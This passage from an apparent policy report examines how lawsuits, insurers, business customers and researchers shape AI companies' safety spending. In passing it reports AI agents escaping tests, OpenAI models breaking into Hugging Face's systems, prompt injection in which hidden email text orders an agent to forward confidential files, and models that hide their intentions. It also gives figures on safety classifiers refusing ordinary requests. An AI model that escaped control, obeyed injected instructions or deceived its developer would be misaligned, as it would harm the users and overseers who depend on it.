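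On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech, and that its app was a service, not a product. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes what the ruling could mean for other software companies.

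The judge also kept Google in the case, which made Character.AI's lack of money matter less. These rulings were preliminary, because a court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The court never tested them at trial. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others.

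On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his family. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely partly on strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

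Other families later sued OpenAI too. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against the company so that they could share evidence and legal rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One case concerned a man who killed his mother and himself. A federal judge has allowed a separate suit over those deaths to go ahead at the same time, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

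The lawsuits have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) shows that in August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Judges can act faster when someone is in danger. In April a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. About a week later a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

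### What changed in the products

CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes several changes Character.AI made after the lawsuits. It added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it sacrificed part of its core business, announcing that under-18s could no longer hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters and could only create stories and videos.

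OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them on 29 September 2025. In mid-September it announced a system to estimate users' ages and give minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT. It began rolling the system out widely in January 2026.

The changes came soon after the suits, which is consistent with liability having prompted them. But nobody had yet won any damages, and the companies faced several other pressures at the same time. The Raines' suit was front-page news. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI, Character.AI and several other companies how they protected children. Five days later Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate, and OpenAI announced its age checks the same day. Publicity and political pressure can evidently produce similar changes, since Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers in late August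 after a Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry.

The lawsuits also added to the regulatory threat. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* counts seven states that introduced bills on AI chatbots in 2025, and the centre, a campaign group, gives much of the credit to cases such as Garcia's. A company that improves its product after a lawsuit may be trying to prevent new legislation as well as another trial.

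The content of OpenAI's changes is somewhat better evidence of its motives than their timing. Fear of politicians and the press would push it to protect children first, while fear of damages should make it protect adults as well, because their families can also sue. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives the ages of the people who died in five of the coordinated cases: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls and age checks could not have helped the three adults, but OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT in October 2025 to respond better to distressed users of any age, as a company worried about damages would.

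### The states' lawsuits of 2026

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by agreeing with them, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the states also blame OpenAI for "cyberhacking agents".

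Seven of the eight attorneys general behind these suits are Republicans, the party that controlled the federal government while it retreated from AI regulation. A company therefore could not count on its allies in Washington to protect it.

OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for young people, including ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter safeguards and parental controls that it had introduced in August. By then Florida had sued and dozens of private suits were under way, but the eight states had not yet sued.

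Lawsuits by states fall between liability and regulation. The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). An attorney general can sue a company for misleading consumers about safety without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. In the model, this raises q. But most attorneys general are elected politicians, so a company that fears them is partly responding to politics.

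The states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI could probably afford to pay as much, but it might worry more about a court order to redesign ChatGPT.

Character.AI had far less money, and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with between $50 million and $100 million in assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company had also been burning through cash, so lawsuits were only part of the trouble.

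Liability stops working as a deterrent once a company is so close to collapse that another lawsuit can take little more from it. Governments then need other ways to influence what happens to the product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy.

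### Whether voluntary standards become legal standards

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which courts judge partly by what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most frontier companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, a company that skips the test will have trouble showing after an attack that it took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. A company that breaks a state safety statute will have similar trouble defending itself, although compliance does not guarantee that a court will find it careful.

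This could help spread safety effort when the threat of regulation is weak, because each company that adopts a practice makes it riskier for the others to go without it. It also means an industry can't protect itself by agreeing to do very little. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

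Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later put the idea into a formula. A precaution is reasonable, and leaving it out is negligent, if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent and P the chance of that loss. If a $5 million test would prevent a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss, its expected benefit is $20 million and a careful company would run it.

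The formula is much harder to apply to AI than to a radio. Nobody can estimate P for an unprecedented accident with much confidence, and judges may fall back on custom. There are only about five frontier companies, so that custom is largely whatever the likely defendants already do. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But Axios notes that victims will find negligence harder to prove while the norms are unsettled.

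Liability can also make companies more cautious about what they promise. A lawyer can cite a safety framework against a company that failed to follow it, and a state can call a reassuring claim about a product deceptive. A company can reduce both risks by being safer, but promising less is easier. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened some promises in 2025. No public evidence shows that they did so on legal advice, although it would have been rational for their lawyers to recommend it.

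### Whether lawsuits discourage testing and written records

Garcia's case shows why a company might not want to record the results of its safety research. Google employees had studied the dangers of an earlier Google model, and Garcia said Character.AI had built its own model on it. The judge ruled that the allegations about the employees' internal reports, if true, could support the inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Without the reports, that claim would have been much weaker.

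Kierans and colleagues believe that good records reduce liability. They cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its legal exposure. A company that does no tests can also be sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could be liable for releasing a model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it, especially because so many experts have warned of the danger that a court could find it foreseeable.

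Both arguments can be right, because the effect depends on what the company does with the results. Records of a problem help a company that fixed it and do the most damage to one that released the model anyway. Fear of lawsuits should therefore encourage tests for faults that developers know how to correct, such as harmful replies to a distressed teenager. It is more likely to discourage research into problems with no known remedy, which includes much of the research on catastrophic risk. If a company learned that its model hides its intentions, for example, it could remove the danger only by withholding the model.

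### The debate over strict liability

After AI agents repeatedly escaped from tests in 2026, more people began to argue that developers should pay for harm from such escapes whether or not they were careless. Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that the law in many places already treats tiger owners this way.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to show which precaution a company should have taken inside a system they cannot inspect. Companies would also have a reason to invent safeguards that no court yet requires. Internal records would be less damaging to companies in court because victims would not need to prove carelessness, though the records could still matter if a court was considering punitive damages.

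In the earlier example, suppose strict liability raised the chance of being held liable from 0.3 to 0.9. The company's expected payment would then rise from 3% to 9% of the $1 trillion harm. If risk is inversely proportional to safety spending, that spending would rise from 17% to 30% of the socially optimal level. This is a large improvement, but the company would still spend much too little because it could not pay more than $100 billion in damages.

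To get around this limit, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The company would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it was still solvent and its victims were alive to sue. But a jury would have the difficult task of deciding how close a minor accident came to a kind of disaster that nobody has seen.

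Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Legislators would probably have to impose it, and this motive would then depend on politics much as regulation does. The European Union abandoned a directive on AI liability in 2025, but from December 2026 a separate product-liability directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation for defective commercial software, including AI.

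Kahn lists other objections, including that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that had to pay for every misuse of a model might stop publishing its weights. Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. One plausible reason is that a company that must pay for an AI accountant's mistakes may want more control over its work, and so prefer to run the accounting service itself.

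It is also unclear who should pay when several companies are involved. One may train a model, another host it, and a third build the agent that a customer misuses. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that the frontier developer is often in the best position to bear the main responsibility, but that those hosting and deploying the model may deserve a share.

### How insurers could enforce safety

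Insurers have their own reason to prevent accidents, because they pay for the damage, and they can charge careful customers less. This could offset what economists call moral hazard, the risk that insured companies become careless because somebody else pays.

Suppose a developer buys $20 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the chance of a full loss at 0.5% a year. The premium must be at least $100 million. If better security lowers that chance to 0.3%, the premium can fall to $60 million. The developer saves $40 million that same year, which may influence managers more than a lawsuit that might never come. If the premium stays at $100 million whatever the developer does, insurance removes the reason to take care.

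Trout lists other tools insurers can use, including inspecting policyholders, making them pay the first part of any loss and refusing cover to those who ignore safety rules. Some insurers have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged policyholders to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers are most useful against rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's own customers, because competition already gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that put buyers off.

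Insurers mostly avoid catastrophic risks. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers also limit payouts for any single event. Policies usually cover the everyday mistakes of AI systems, though often only because insurers haven't excluded them.

Insurers wrote more of those exclusions in 2025 as losses from AI mounted. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that by December AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to limit their exposure to mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said that the industry saw AI as too much of a "black box". Insurers also have reason to fear losses that arrive together. House fires are mostly independent of one another, but thousands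 of companies may use the same AI model, and a single fault could bring claims from all of them at once.

Riedenstein hopes this retreat will make AI safer, because companies that want cover will have to prove they deserve it. When insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became standard. Insurers could easily require this because it was cheap and simple to check, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a frontier model will deceive its developer.

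The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, some of which may respond by asking developers to promise to compensate them for losses. Frontier developers are less affected because they can pay for everyday claims themselves. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the retreat as a problem for the economy and proposes policies to create a healthy AI insurance market. If Allen is right, exclusions may slow the spread of AI without making the most powerful models much safer.

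### A mutual insurer for frontier companies

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that the courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI's risks alone, and that settlements rarely lead to an expert investigation of what went wrong.

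A mutual insurer would reduce the temptation to free-ride on rivals' safety work. If one company discovers a better way to control AI agents, its competitors can often copy it, so no company has enough reason to pay for the research. An insurer that covers all of them would benefit from every accident the discovery prevented. Each member would also lose money when another had an accident, so members would have a reason to insist on high standards from one another, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island.

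Insurers' inspections would matter more than the cover they provide. Adding $20 billion of cover to a company that can already pay $100 billion raises the share of the harm it bears in the $1 trillion example only from 3% to 3.6%. An insurer would have much more influence if it could refuse to cover a model until the developer fixed a fault, and if the developer could not operate without cover.

For that reason, Trout (2025) favours a law requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophe. The law would not cover routine risks, so that the insurer did not spend its time on small claims. It would also bar developers from using captives, which are insurers that a single company owns and controls. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the law by moving money between its own accounts.

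Trout answers the objection that nobody knows how to price a catastrophe that has never happened by noting that insurers have had to price other rare disasters, including nuclear accidents and terrorism. But Kierans and colleagues point out that American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Although this helps victims get paid quickly, it does nothing to limit the damage an accident can do.

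A mutual's members might also go easy on one another, since each will want leniency when its own model is behind schedule. The nuclear industry's inspectors had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. An AI insurer would have no comparable backing unless a government required companies to buy its cover, and companies that expect no such requirement have little reason to create a strict insurer.

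## What business customers require

Businesses that buy AI models can refuse to pay until the developer fixes a fault, a power that AI insurers mostly lack. A company that builds a model into its own products also has a reason to use this power, because it bears much of the cost when the model fails. It should therefore pay more for a safer model or make safety a condition of the contract.

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a bereaved passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told the passenger that the airline would refund part of a fare after the flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

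As a simplified example, suppose an airline's chatbot handles 10 million conversations a year and each serious mistake costs the airline $200. If the model makes such a mistake once in 10,000 conversations, its mistakes cost the airline $200,000 a year. With a model that makes one in 50,000, they cost $40,000. The airline should be willing to pay up to $160,000 a year more for the second model.

That sum covers only the losses that reach the airline, so it includes nothing for preventing a catastrophe that would hurt other people.

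### What buyers ask for

Rules that bind buyers are better evidence of what they need than developers' advertising. Since January 2025, financial firms in the European Union have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Their contracts with technology suppliers must state where the supplier will process data and how well the service must perform. If the supplier supports a critical function, the firm must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for ending the contract.

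In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to bar AI suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December it told agencies to obtain model or system cards when they buy language models, as part of a policy against political bias in AI. The federal government was asking for some disclosure as a customer in the same year that it dropped most of its plans to require it through regulation.

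The table lists the most common requirements and how much each does about catastrophic risk.

| What buyers ask for | What it protects them from | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security certification | Break-ins at the supplier that expose their data | Some, since the same defences make model weights harder to steal |
| Limits on storing data and training on it | Leaks of trade secrets and personal records | None, and they can make misuse harder to detect |
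| Audit rights | Hidden weaknesses in a service they depend on | Little, unless auditors also test for dangerous capabilities |
| Indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal losses | Mainly copyright claims over a model's output | Almost none |
| Reliability | Wrong answers, failed tasks and interruptions | Little, except where it includes honest reports of what an agent did |
| Resistance to hijacked instructions, and control over agents | Agents that leak files or exceed their authority | The most, since an agent that ignores its limits could do far more than commercial damage |

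An agent that reads material from outsiders can be hijacked by instructions hidden in it. An email might contain a hidden order to forward confidential files, for example, and the agent might obey it as if its user had written it. A developer that wants to sell agents to banks has to reduce this risk, and some of that work also helps keep agents inside their test environments. But a model that has learned to ignore strangers' orders could still deceive its developer.

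In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. These indemnities give a developer a reason to stop its model from reproducing protected text, but no reason to test whether the model can attack a power grid.

### Customers' privacy and the search for misuse

A developer can catch more misuse if it keeps records of what people ask its models to do. But many businesses want zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes this conflict for the company's Mythos-class models, a highly capable group that includes Fable 5.1.

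Anthropic had seen many attempts at misuse over the previous months, including cyberattacks in which agents did damage autonomously. Some attackers had stolen a business customer's login credentials. A developer can hardly detect such theft without watching for abnormal traffic, so customers also stood to gain from monitoring, as long as it did not expose their data.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise it had worked out with more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies. Anthropic would still look for misuse, but customers would keep the data in cloud storage they control. The system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

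For almost three months, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which left it with fewer records in which to look for misuse of two of its most capable models. It probably did this to avoid losing sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that summer.

Business customers thus pushed Anthropic to build a new safeguard and to relax an existing one in the meantime. The relaxed safeguard matters more for catastrophic risk than most of what buyers ask for, because it can reveal that someone is using a model to prepare a large attack.

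### How much safety a developer's customers will pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much safety effort a developer makes to satisfy business customers when it sells one model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers, and only the agencies lose money when it gives bad advice. The developer faces no liability or damage to its reputation, so it invests in safety only because a safer model earns higher fees. These assumptions isolate this motive from the others.

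The game has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using it. The result depends on what both would lose if they failed to agree, and on their bargaining power.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for travellers, each choosing how much to sell in the light of what the others sell.

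Everyone looks ahead, so the developer chooses its safety training with the later bargaining in mind. An agency's cost for each booking is

c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including the accidents that no training would prevent. The second term is the extra cost of accidents that more training would prevent. It starts at b and shrinks as the amount of safety training, n, grows, at a rate determined by the exponent β.

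Suppose a is $1.00, b is $0.80 and β is 0.5. A booking then costs $1.80 with 1 unit of training, $1.40 with 4 units, $1.20 with 16 and $1.10 with 64. The first 3 extra units save 40 cents a booking, while the last 48 save only 10 cents.

An agency adds training until the next unit costs as much as it saves. Let λ be the price of a unit, and A the profit an agency loses for each dollar that its cost per booking rises. The agency then wants a total of

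k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If A is 160 times λ, the agency wants 16 units. If its profits become twice as sensitive to cost, it wants about 25.

### Why competition helps and bargaining hurts

Competition gives the agencies a strong reason to invest in safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take bookings from its rivals. The agency gains from those bookings, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when travellers switch agencies. In Tsoy's model, each agency therefore buys more safety training than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. With 20 agencies, β at 0.5 and moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), it buys nearly four times that amount.

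A more crowded market is not necessarily safer. Each new agency takes bookings from the others, and an agency with fewer bookings saves less by making each one cheaper. Tsoy finds that each agency wants less training as the number of agencies rises.

The developer's training, by contrast, helps every agency at once. It is less relevant to each agency's work than the agency's own data, so Tsoy assumes that n units of it have the effect of only n^ρ units, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units from the developer have the effect of 5.

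Suppose 20 agencies each want 16 units of safety work, a unit costs the same for everyone, and the agencies pay by subscription. If the developer provides the equivalent of 5 units, each agency adds 11. If it provides the equivalent of 10, each adds 6. The chatbots end up equally safe either way, and the developer's extra work only saves the agencies money.

With half the bargaining power, the developer collects half those savings through its fees. It gains most by providing 25 units, but the developer and the agencies together would gain most if it provided 100, so it invests too little. The agencies would be willing to pay for the difference as a group, but each negotiates alone and would rather the others paid.

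The developer's safety effort also depends on how customers pay. If the fee rises with use, as it does when developers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), each booking becomes more expensive and the agencies use the model less. The developer then gains less from safety training, and in this example provides about 15 units instead of 25.

A developer with many customers may provide so much training that the customers add none of their own. If 100 agencies each wanted 16 units of training and nothing else changed, the developer would provide the equivalent of about 19, but the best amount for the developer, the agencies and the travellers together would be about 23. At this scale, the developer's underinvestment makes the product itself less safe. The figure of 23 is too low in one respect, because it leaves out any harm that travellers suffer without compensation.

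Tsoy also considers what happens if the developer becomes liable. A law that only moved some of the agencies' existing costs to the developer would not change anyone's safety training, because the developer would raise its fees to match. New liability would usually increase safety investment, but it would also reduce profits and therefore how much everyone could gain from a safer product.

The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Its cost equation describes frequent, small errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, that become rarer as training data accumulates. The equation includes only harm that costs the agencies money.

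In an extension with several kinds of fault, each kind has its own value of b, and firms decide separately how much to spend on training against each. A fault that causes buyers no loss has a b of zero, so firms do not train against it, however much they spend on the others. In practice, training against one fault can affect others, since teaching a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request can make it more likely to refuse other kinds.

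### Whether companies that sell to businesses do more

If business customers sustain safety effort, companies that depend on them should put more effort into safety than companies that depend on consumers. Anthropic fits this pattern best. Businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue in June 2026, and more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). Anthropic also had the highest safety score in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta and xAI, which rely much more on consumers and advertising, had the lowest scores of the five frontier companies in July 2026.

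The link between selling to businesses and scoring well is weaker among companies in the middle of the ranking. Google sells AI to businesses through its large cloud division, yet it scored lower than OpenAI, whose best-known product is a consumer chatbot. Results are also mixed outside the frontier group. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, had the three highest scores in the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, but Mistral, which also sells largely to businesses, scored only 18 out of 100.

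Changes in safety effort are a fairer test of business customers' influence than levels of effort. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the safety score of Anthropic, which has the most business customers, rose by only 0.02. OpenAI's rose by 0.18, Google's by 0.25 and Meta's by 0.26, while xAI's fell by 0.58. These differences are small, and Meta's gain partly reflects its decision to answer the institute's survey, but they do not support the idea that business customers were driving improvement.

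Even if a company's safety work perfectly matched what its business customers require, that would not show which came first. Anthropic did safety research for about two years before it began to sell Claude in March 2023, so business customers cannot have been its original reason for doing that research. They may have chosen Anthropic later because it already seemed careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on businesses. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

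The following summer provided a rough test of whether those customers had chosen Anthropic for its safety. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which should have alarmed any business about to give an agent access to its own systems. If safety decided sales, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, instead describes a quarter in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow for the company.

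Mowshowitz's explanation is mostly that users disliked several of Anthropic's Claude models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Export controls complicate the comparison, because they had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market until about the start of the quarter. Some buyers may also have been bound by contracts, and OpenAI might have done even better without the break-in. Still, the episode suggests that many businesses will accept a worse safety record for a more useful model.

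The evidence is more consistent with buyers requiring a minimum level of safety than with their paying more for additional safety. A bank's security team, for example, may reject developers that lack a certificate, then choose among the rest by performance and price. If so, customers would keep developers from falling below the minimum but give those already above it little reason to do more.

### What Anthropic told investors about customers and delay

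Anthropic's prospectus, which the company published on 26 October 2026, contains some unusually specific facts about what safety costs.

Anthropic delayed the start of training on a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The article also reports a warning that safety measures may slow the company's technical progress compared with its competitors' and affect its revenue growth.

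Revenue growth of 45% in a quarter is about 13% a month. If all of that growth had depended on new models arriving on time, a month's delay would have lowered revenue by roughly $650 million for each month Anthropic stayed behind schedule. The true cost was probably much lower, because much of the growth came from models already on sale and Anthropic could use the time for other work.

Business customers' requirements only partly explain this delay. Better security may protect their data as well as the weights, but few of them would have noticed if training had begun on time. Anthropic also had its own commercial reason to delay, because a thief who copied the weights would have the company's most valuable asset. The delay also reduced the catastrophic risk from a stolen model.

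The prospectus is less encouraging about how customers respond to restraint. In it, Nolan reports, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits on the use of the company's models, could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. These customers would be concerned about what happens to their own business if the government turns against their supplier, rather than about the limits themselves.

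EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes warnings that Anthropic's products could harm people and that this could be costly for the company. In such cases, preventing harm to others also protects shareholders, but the two aims can conflict. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

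Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay that AI companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus as more cautious, and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did the same.

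Conditional restraint fits what customers reward. A buyer may value a developer's evaluators if they find faults in the product, but a developer that slows down alone offers a weaker model than its rivals. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A company that earns most of its money from businesses could have to choose between pausing a release and meeting its revenue target whenever a competitor releases a better model.

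### Buyers who want fewer limits or lower prices

Some safeguards make a model worse for the businesses that pay for it. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested classifiers meant to stop people from extracting dangerous information. The classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%. Later versions added less computation, but a retailer that never asks about pathogens gains nothing from such a filter and may face higher prices, slower answers or the occasional needless refusal.

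Price became a bigger concern in 2026 as businesses used agents for longer tasks. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". He considered some open models just as good. Axios wrote that a cut in business spending would hurt every developer but could hurt Anthropic more, because it relies heavily on business customers.

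*Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, says that cost and trust matter to business buyers. Forrester expects shareholder pressure to change how Anthropic prices and packages its products. If prices rise, more customers will have to decide how much they are willing to pay for a supplier they trust.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a cheaper alternative. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. A business that runs such a model itself keeps its data away from the developer, which meets one of the most common procurement requirements, but the developer cannot monitor how the business uses the model.

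In Tsoy's model, cheap alternatives do not reduce a developer's safety investment as long as the developer stays in the market. They give customers a better option if negotiations fail, so the developer has to charge less, but an extra unit of safety training is worth as much to customers as before. Customers who switch lose the benefit of the developer's training. In the example with 100 agencies, an agency that moved to an untrained open model would buy its own 16 units, while those that stayed would have the equivalent of 19.

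Lower fees matter more for safety work that no customer wants to buy. Tsoy's developer has no such work to pay for, but a real company funds catastrophic-risk research from its revenue or its investors' money. Strong price competition could make that research harder to afford without making the company's products less reliable.

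## Keeping and recruiting researchers

Researchers can press a company for safety work that no customer wants to buy. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so rival companies compete to hire them. Many of these researchers fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and if a company neglects that risk, they may leave, turn down its job offers or criticise it in public. The company therefore has a reason to do safety work, as well as pay well, to recruit and keep them.

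### What researchers' loyalty is worth

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave (exit) or speak up and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to speak up before they leave. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers have more reason to listen to a researcher who might otherwise join a rival.

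Suppose closing a safety programme would make each of a company's 100 leading researchers 5 percentage points more likely to leave. The company should then expect to lose five more of them. If each costs $20 million to replace, including recruitment and delays, keeping the programme is worth $100 million to the company.

A safety programme helps keep researchers only if they care about it and would notice if it ended. If half of them would not notice, the programme is worth only $50 million. Researchers also need a safer employer to go to. If every rival is equally careless, a researcher who objects has to give up frontier research, which fewer people will do.

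The company may also have a cheaper way to keep its staff. If bonuses of $500,000 each, or $50 million in total, would prevent the extra departures, a company that cared only about retention would pay the bonuses and close the programme.

### Why some researchers accept less pay

Companies can pay less to people who believe in the work. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled a worker whose effort, e, is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort lowers the worker's utility by e²/2. Success earns the worker a bonus, b, and also brings satisfaction worth θ if the worker shares the employer's mission. A worker who shares the mission therefore chooses e = b + θ.

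An employer that has to match a good outside offer pays a bonus of

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

where u is the value of the outside offer and w is the fixed wage, which the worker gets even if the project fails. Suppose u − w is 0.18 and θ is 0.2. The bonus is then 0.4, while a worker indifferent to the mission would need 0.6. If a rival's bid raises u − w to 0.32, the two bonuses rise to 0.6 and 0.8. The motivated worker's discount is still 0.2, but it has shrunk from a third of the indifferent worker's bonus to a quarter. A shared mission therefore counts for less as rivals bid more.

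Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching workers to a mission can make an organisation more expensive to change. If a company that recruited people with a promise of caution became careless, the mission would motivate them less and the company would have to raise their pay. A company might therefore keep up its safety work even after its leaders had lost interest.

Staff can also change how much harm a company does. In the model that de Bettignies and Robinson (2015) set out in *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?*, a company chooses an amount, a, of some profitable but harmful activity. Its profit is π(a), and S(a) is the benefit to society as a whole, which is the profit minus the harm to the public. Self-interested workers don't mind what the company does, so with them it chooses the most profitable amount, a₀. Socially responsible workers give society's benefit a weight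 of ρ, between 0 and 1, and a company that hires them maximises

π(a) + ρ[S(a) − S(a₀)]

The second term is the pay they will give up in return for less harm.

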